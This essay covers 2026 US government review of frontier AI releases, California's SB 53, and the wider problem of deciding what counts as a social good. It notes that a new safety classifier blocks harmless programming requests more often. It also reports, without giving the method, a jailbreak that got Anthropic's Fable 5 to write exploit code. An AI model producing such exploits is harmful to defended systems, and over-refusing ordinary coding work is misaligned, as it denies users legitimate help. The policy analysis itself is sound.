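No US federal law requires a developer to submit an AI model for review. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government came under pressure to do more because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

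On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early and use it to protect important systems. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer. The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It concerns only cyber capabilities,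 so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after American and British officials, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

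The concern turned out to be a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

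Officials had therefore got a frontier AI product withdrawn and changed within three weeks, but it is less clear that this made anyone safer. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including some much weaker ones, and the new classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could check its claim because most of the models it compared were its own or competitors' public products. The episode also shows a limit of review before release, since thousands of hours of testing did not settle whether the safeguards were good enough for the government.

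OpenAI's next model was delayed for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, that around 20 partners had access at launch, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. The White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

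That was a delay of 13 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company had been planning an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. Those changes could have been to the model, its safeguards or the release plan, so his statement is weaker evidence of a changed product than Anthropic's new classifier.

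### The unpublished framework and the accord

Both interventions came before the framework was ready. On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

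People familiar with the talks have disclosed some of the framework's contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies review them in high-security facilities that log all access, and the developer's employees may face limits on using the model during the review. Such limits would be unusual, because most proposals for review do not cover what a company does with a model before releasing it.

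The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. Without a public list of reviews and their results, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework itself has changed, delayed or blocked a model.

A published agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and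 the government's AI task force set deadlines for the agreement's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors.

The accord is too new to have a track record. An audit could reveal problems that a company would prefer to ignore, but an auditor who depends on that company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The accord also does not legally require a company to hold a model back because of what an auditor finds.

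OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that a developer's internal review can stop a release. It is not evidence for government review, although the events of June may have made OpenAI more cautious.

### Licensing in practice

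Critics of several political persuasions argue that the voluntary system is really a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of this argument. It contends that the executive now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, expects the system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's.

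The argument depends on what happens to a company that declines review. Suppose that review delays a new model by two weeks, and that a suspension after release would cost ten weeks' sales. A company that cares only about sales should accept the review if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by more than 20 percentage points, which a developer could easily believe after June. No official has to make a threat, and the company can truthfully say that it volunteered.

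Some evidence suggests that this account is too simple. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Developers also have their own reasons to want government testers, who know about classified threats and can find faults before criminals do. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

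An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have required permits for AI models without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked such a requirement. This is probably right about a formal permit. But the government based its action against Anthropic on existing national security powers, and a company that is losing customers every day may prefer fixing the problem to waiting for a court ruling.

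The system so far gives the government much of the power of licensing but gives developers few of the safeguards, so a proper licence would in some ways be better for them. An applicant normally knows the requirements, gets a decision by a certain date and can appeal. Under the current system, taking part in testing did not protect Anthropic, and the Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standard would satisfy it.

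That is why several critics want a law rather than a return to no review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) neutrally presents legislators with a choice between voluntary cooperation and compulsory testing. It also warns that voluntary review leaves a gap if a major developer refuses to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

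Others object to any advance veto, no matter how carefully Congress writes it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and compares the danger with China's control over the content AI products may produce. A published standard limited to hacking would reduce this danger, because officials would have to explain any refusal in terms of that standard.

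### California's first year

California requires developers to disclose risks rather than get approval before release. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

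SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Without SB 53, the group could at most have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. However, a company that expects such complaints can weaken the law's effect by making its framework vaguer.

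*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews California's SB 53 a year after its passage. It treats the law as a response to a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting leaves people exposed. California chose to collect evidence first, trusting companies to manage risks while giving officials ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report finds that California still needs stronger independent evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, though the report's criticisms do not particularly favor AI companies.

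SB 53 gives the state no power to delay a release, and there is no well-documented case of a developer altering or withholding a model because of it. Its supporters could fairly say that the law is meant to inform later rules. The number and quality of incident reports would then be a better test of its first year than changes to products, but much of that material is confidential.

Some campaigners have asked a California court to go much further and halt development of the most advanced models. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on the state's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

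Courts are normally the last to intervene, but the suit asks one to act before the feared disaster. It would also cover models that companies train and use internally, which a rule about release can miss. But a judge would have to decide, without an agency's staff or an agreed test, how dangerous the next model might be. An order would also bind only the companies in the case. The suit has not yet changed or stopped any model.

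### Secret rules and large firms

Governments have good reasons to keep some test questions secret. If developers knew exactly which hacking tasks the benchmark included, they could train a model to fail those tasks while leaving its other abilities intact. Publishing the tasks might also help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes, which kinds of ability matter or how a company can appeal. China publishes its pass marks, so developers there know what to design for.

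Keeping the review framework secret also favours the companies that have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Even if the framework were published, reviews would burden small firms more. If the staff and security for one review cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%.

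The usual reply is to exempt small firms, as California does for its heaviest duties. But an exemption based on revenue can exclude a small company with a very capable model, and a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. A threshold based on tested ability, like the one in the executive order, avoids both problems, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the testing requirement applies to it.

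Exempting small developers from review may not help them. Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Trusted partners also gain an advantage, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems or build new products weeks before its competitors. The choice of partners would be easier to defend if it followed published criteria, such as how many people depend on a partner's systems.

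### Rival countries and downloadable models

The most common argument against review is that it helps foreign competitors. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releases and exports could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win customers for their competing models. Concern about Europe's competitiveness was already one reason the EU simplified its rules and postponed its checks, and the American order presents review as compatible with leading the world in AI.

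A short review probably reduces a lead by less than this argument suggests. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and every new model waits 30 days. Customers would always use models about a month older than they otherwise would, so the lead in released products would fall to three months and stay there. The delays would not accumulate unless they also slowed research. The reported limits on employees' access could slow it, since developers use their newest models to build the next ones. Letting research continue under close supervision during the review would better protect the American lead, but it would increase the risk if the model itself was dangerous.

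China also reviews AI services offered to the public before launch, so it is not an unregulated rival to a cautious United States. But Chinese and American officials check for different things. A Chinese company can satisfy the censors with a model that American officials would consider a dangerous hacking tool, and it does not need to file a model meant only for foreign customers.

Restrictions on foreigners create a separate problem. When Anthropic shut off its models in June, customers everywhere lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy connects American review with other countries' worries about AI sovereignty, meaning their ability to rely on AI that another state cannot switch off. A country with such worries may turn to downloadable models, including Chinese ones, which no American review would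 cover.

These open-weight models are the hardest problem for every regime. Review before release would also be most valuable for them, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The EU partly recognises this. It exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The American framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although officials worry about releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US government could review American open-weight models, but it has no power over what developers in China publish.

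The government kept the public from using Fable for nearly three weeks, although other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the suspension gave defenders almost no protection against this particular technique.

Review makes more sense for abilities that no available model has yet. Even a few weeks of it can help if trusted partners use the time to find and repair flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan, who generally oppose restrictions on AI, accept voluntary testing for this reason. Suppose a comparable open-weight model will appear in six months, and repairing the most important systems takes four months. A 30-day head start would be too short, but a staged release that gives defenders the model for four months would leave two months to spare. If the repairs take a year, no review of American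 models can give defenders enough time, and hospitals and power companies need other protection.

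## Who decides what counts as a social good

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI model should not help criminals hack into hospitals, but most attempts to shape a technology start with less agreement. The designer of a messaging service, for example, has to weigh users' privacy against the need to catch criminals who use the service, and people who value both disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

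Compensating people after a technology harms them seems to require less agreement about what is good for society than shaping its design before deployment. A court that compensates a burned child must find out who caused the fire and what the injury cost, but it doesn't need a view of the good life. Regulating after harm therefore appeals to people who think a divided society should avoid official goals.

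Regulating after harm and shaping design beforehand differ less than they seem to, because courts must first decide what counts as harm. In 2021 the US Supreme Court heard a case against TransUnion, a credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. TransUnion had sent the false reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the false flag. The other 6,332 could not sue over it, even though their files contained the same flag. The justices disagreed more about whether these people had been injured than about what TransUnion had done.

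Even a quarrel between neighbours can raise the question of who decides what counts as a social good. In 1879 an English court stopped a confectioner from using noisy machinery beside a consulting room that a doctor had recently built. The economist Ronald Coase later pointed out that protecting the doctor harmed the confectioner, so the judges had to decide whose work had the better claim. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who describes legal disputes as "moments of contestation between disparate understandings of the good".

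A design requirement makes one choice for every user, whereas a court rules on a particular injury and leaves the company that has to pay free to choose its own design. But damages large enough to make endless feeds unprofitable would remove them as surely as a ban. Liability needs little agreement about values when the injury is a burn, but much more when it is a loss of privacy or an addiction to a social network.

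### The dilemma of societal alignment

Collingridge asked whether "we" can get technology to do what "we" want. Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, object that he never made clear who "we" are. They describe a second difficulty, the *dilemma of societal alignment*, which is how to involve many different publics, work out what they need, and get research and industry to meet those needs. Collingridge worried about effects that nobody foresees and technologies that nobody can change. Even a government that could foresee every effect of a messaging service, and change the service at will, would still have to choose which version it should be.

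Ribeiro and colleagues use "dilemma" loosely, to mean a difficult problem rather than a choice between two bad options. The dilemma they describe combines several problems. People disagree about what is good, and even when they agree, the gains and losses from a technology fall on different people. Their values may also change once they have lived with it, and whoever defines the good may define it to suit themselves. These problems need different remedies. Compensation, for example, can help people who lose money, but it does little for people who think a product is wrong.

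### Three designs for a messaging service

Suppose a country has to choose one design for its main messaging service. Design A encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Design B does the same, but each phone first checks pictures against a list of known child abuse images. Under Design C, the company keeps a key and opens messages when a court orders it to, which gives the police roughly the access that the Clipper chip was meant to provide.

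Three equally large groups rank the designs:

- The privacy group wants as little access as possible. It ranks them A, B, C.
- The child protection group cares most about finding abuse images. It ranks them B, C, A.
- The warrant group thinks the police should be able to search a suspect's messages, but objects to checking everybody's. It ranks them C, A, B.

If the country votes on two designs at a time, A beats B by two groups to one, with the votes of the privacy and warrant groups. B beats C with the votes of the privacy and child protection groups, and C beats A with the votes of the child protection and warrant groups. Every design loses to another, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each group does. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

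A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the design left out of the first vote always wins. If parliament first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C and A, the final winner is B.

The groups' disagreement produces a cycle only because the warrant group cares about whether the search covers suspects or everyone, while the other two care about how much access to allow. If the warrant group ranked the designs C, B, A, all three groups would still disagree, but only about how much access to allow, and B, the middle option, would beat both of the others. If a large electorate ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 9% of the time. Real opinions are not random, and political scientists have found few clear cycles in actual elections.

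The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule can remove the problem completely. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, whatever the individual rankings are. He added three conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
2. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
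3. No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem is that no method can meet all of these requirements.

Awarding points is a reasonable voting method, but it breaks the second condition. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the designs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C. If the government drops C, which nobody ranked first, the winner changes, because A then beats B by three votes to two.

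Arrow's theorem shows that every method that uses only rankings fails for some possible set of opinions, though the opinions people actually hold may cause no trouble. A method that also compares how much people care can escape this result. The theorem doesn't prove that the public interest is meaningless or that every democratic decision is arbitrary, although some people cite it as proof. It also gives no reason to leave decisions to courts, since a panel of judges can vote in a cycle too. The groups can still agree on some choices. If all three ranked a fourth design, which sold private messages to advertisers, below A, B and C, the country could reject it without difficulty.

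### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis uses the information that rankings leave out. Analysts estimate what people would pay for each option and choose the one with the largest total. The table shows how many dollars a year an average member of each group might pay to have each design instead of the group's least favorite.

| Group | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
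| Privacy | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Child protection | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Warrant | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 35 | 21 | 17 |
| Total if the privacy group could pay only a third as much | 15 | 15 | 17 |

A wins because the privacy group would pay the most. But if that group were poorer and could pay only a third as much, C would move from last place to first, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Analysts can correct for this by counting a dollar as worth more to a poor person, as Britain's finance ministry allows, but somebody has to decide how much more.

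A policy with a large total benefit can also leave some people worse off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of electricity prices that vary during the day. Some households can run their appliances when power is cheap, but others cannot change their routines or afford the equipment. If 60 households each save $50 a year and 40 each pay $40 more, the net gain is $1,400, so the policy passes. The winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, but the test does not require them to.

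Cost-benefit analysis works best when people agree on what to count, such as the fires and deaths prevented by making lighters harder to operate. It is less useful for deciding whether the state may search everyone's pictures.

### Rights, common goals and serious harms

Treating rights as limits means that a large gain for some people cannot justify violating the rights of others. Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth and needed to protect rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners and cameras that scan faces in public without consent.

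Rights can rule out a design. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required the messaging service Telegram to help the security services decrypt messages. The judges held that this requirement would weaken encryption for all users and was out of proportion to its aims, which counts strongly against design C. The ruling does not settle the choice between designs A and B, because abused children have rights too. In such conflicts, judges ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim and whether a milder measure would achieve it, so they still have to weigh interests. Rights also give little guidance on which useful technologies a society should develop.

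The economist Mariana Mazzucato wants governments to decide openly what counts as a social good. In a 2023 article on the economics of the common good, she argued that they should set collective goals as well as correct market failures. Her approach has five principles: a clear purpose, participation in setting it, shared learning, wide access to the results with a fair division of the rewards, and accountability. Under a 2022 US law, for instance, chipmakers that sought more than $150 million in public money had to plan childcare for their workers and share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

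Mazzucato's principles improve on an unconditional subsidy, and they make it harder for a minister to announce a goal that nobody has discussed. But they do not remove disagreement. The three groups could all help set a goal for messaging and still vote in a cycle.

A more modest standard is to act early only against harms that nearly everyone considers serious. People with different religions and politics can agree that soldiers should not blind one another, even if they disagree about why. This standard has supported some of the more successful early rules, but it is too narrow to help decide whether public money should go to AI that assists workers.

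For AI, people don't even agree on which harm is the most serious. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three influential texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears human extinction and wants international limits on AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen fears stagnation and sees regulation as a cause of it. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on injustice to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology. All three could probably support a rule against AI-designed plagues, but Andreessen would see a rule that slowed AI development as a serious harm in itself.

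### Values that change with the technology

These standards all assume that people's values stay stable long enough to be measured. In a 1969 poll, most Americans said in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. In August 1978, weeks after the birth of the first baby conceived this way, 60% approved of it. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, hundreds of thousands of users protested that it exposed their activities. The company added privacy controls but kept the feature, and such feeds later became normal.

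The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argue that a technology can change the values people use to judge it, which adds to the difficulty of the Collingridge dilemma. In online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, they found people working out what privacy meant as they discussed the device. Designers who follow today's values may therefore impose them on people who will not share them, but assuming that people will get used to a product can excuse almost any design.

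Whether acceptance of a technology shows approval depends partly on why people changed their minds. With in vitro fertilisation, people learned that the babies were healthy, and couples who disapproved could avoid the procedure. People who disliked the News Feed had to accept it or lose touch with their friends, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of approval. Researchers could study why people changed their minds by asking the same people several times and including those who never adopted the product.

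In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University held a public forum on AI glasses. The report by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers opinions about the devices as they might be ten years later and compares participants with a control group. Such forums can show what people expect to accept, though people may be wrong about their future values.

### Official goals and market choices

Liberals object to official goals even when the goals are well chosen, because they believe that adults should decide for themselves how to live and that a state which promotes one idea of the good treats people with other ideas unfairly. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people often agree that the government should have a plan without agreeing on its aims. He compared them to travellers who commit to a journey before choosing a destination, most of whom may end up somewhere they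 did not want to go.

A market can avoid the majority cycle. If three companies offered designs A, B and C, each group could use the one it preferred, and nobody would need a ranking for the whole country. This is a strong argument for leaving features that affect only the user, such as the colour of a phone, to the market.

The argument for leaving the choice to markets is weaker for messaging, because people need to use the same service as their friends, and the largest service may win even if few people like its design. The child protection group also cares about images sent on services it does not use. Someone will therefore choose for other people, whether a legislature or a company's managers. Markets also give more weight to people with more money, as the row for the poorer privacy group illustrates.

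The reply shows that leaving design to the market is not neutral, but not that officials would choose better. Customers who dislike a company's choice can sometimes leave, but citizens usually cannot escape a law. The liberal objection is therefore a good reason to prefer rules that leave several designs available.

### Industry's influence on the official view

Officials may also adopt an industry's idea of the good. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now known as *regulatory capture*. This can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and a few cents to each citizen, so the firms send experts to every meeting. Officials also depend on those firms for technical information.

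In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in US state AI policy. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports, and they concluded that industry carried disproportionate weight. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

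The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they mentioned no risks in agriculture. About one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while 57% of the research documents used for comparison did. The committees largely ignored the option of slowing or refusing AI. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite an argument that regulating by risk is a value judgement because it takes adoption for granted.

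This evidence suggests capture but doesn't prove it. The count of participants covers only New Jersey. Eleven of the 18 states gave economic growth as a reason for their work, so they may have favoured AI before any company spoke to them. The research documents came from a collection about risks, so they would naturally mention more risks. The committees also discussed some problems more often than the researchers did, including AI that works worse for some groups of people, a subject companies have little reason to promote.

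Inviting everyone to comment does not guarantee that a wider range of people will influence policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined government consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, and found that officials in all three countries made little visible use of the comments. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments and firms only 9%. In Colombia, more than half of the responses came from academia.

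### Britain's GM Nation debate

Britain tried something much larger in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* and promised to consider the public's views alongside those of its experts (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). Anyone could attend a public meeting or complete a feedback form. According to The Open University, the organisers also set up ten discussion groups that excluded people already involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning of the debate and again at the end.

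People returned 36,557 forms. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a page by the campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The people who filled in forms had chosen to take part, so *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) tested for bias by comparing their answers with those of a representative sample. That sample, described in Ipsos' *GM Food*, was 1,363 people interviewed at home. Worry was widespread, with 85% thinking that people knew too little about the long-term effects on health. But 44% also thought GM crops could benefit the environment, and 56% thought they could benefit developing countries. The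 independent evaluators concluded that the debate had exaggerated the strength of opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

More forms would not have solved this problem. Suppose a fifth of the population strongly opposes a technology, and these opponents are ten times as likely as other people to send in a form. They will send 71% of the forms, whether the total is a thousand or a million.

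A parliamentary committee called the GM public debate a missed opportunity (*Conduct of the GM public debate*, TSO, 2003). It blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an absurdly tight deadline. As a result, it said, important scientific and economic evidence came out too late to inform the debate.

In March 2004 the British government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. It based these decisions mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon abandoned the crop, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers grew no commercial GM crops over the next two decades. The debate probably made strict conditions easier to defend, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the field trials, the protests and the supermarkets' reluctance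 to sell GM food.

### Asking the public about AI

*Deliberative polling* is meant to avoid both self-selection and hasty answers. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). In October 2025 Stanford used this method to study Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, and the researchers compared them with control groups. A result of 50% among the 52 Colorado participants could be wrong by about 14 percentage points through chance alone.

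Even a consultation with a good sample can ask a narrow question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a similar exercise with 503 people in India and the United States, in which Microsoft, PayPal and other companies took part. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents, so the organisers had settled that part of the matter before the discussion began.

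OpenAI tried to connect public input directly to a product. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 chatbot requests and ranked four possible answers to every request. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

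OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. That is more than most consultations achieve. But the company chose the requests, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. Participants also had to read English. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that earlier projects funded by the company had found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

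Public input can measurably change a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model trained on principles that members of the public helped write. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the developer's own principles, and did equally well on language and math tests. The method is therefore practical, though companies still decide whether to use it.

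California opened its programme to every resident in May 2026. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), a questionnaire on AI and work ran until July, followed by small group discussions. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Participants therefore wanted both remedies after harm and rules beforehand. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* says the responses will help shape what the state does next, which leaves officials considerable freedom in how they use them.

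Broad themes attract support partly because they do not force anyone to give something up. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, when they tested AI agents that represent people in policy discussions. In all 1,000 trial discussions with simulated people, the agents agreed on a written policy at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more disagreement.

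Next, 746 real people took part in the budget exercise. Most preferred taking part themselves to being represented by an agent, but preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for. However, in nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage, much as confident speakers do at a public meeting.

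In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly to give the public a say in how fast AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would protect it from some forms of capture but leave it without a state to enforce its decisions. Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens helped change the country's abortion law because parliament took up its proposal and put the question to a binding referendum in 2018. AI companies could ignore a global assembly unless governments had agreed beforehand to act on its conclusions.
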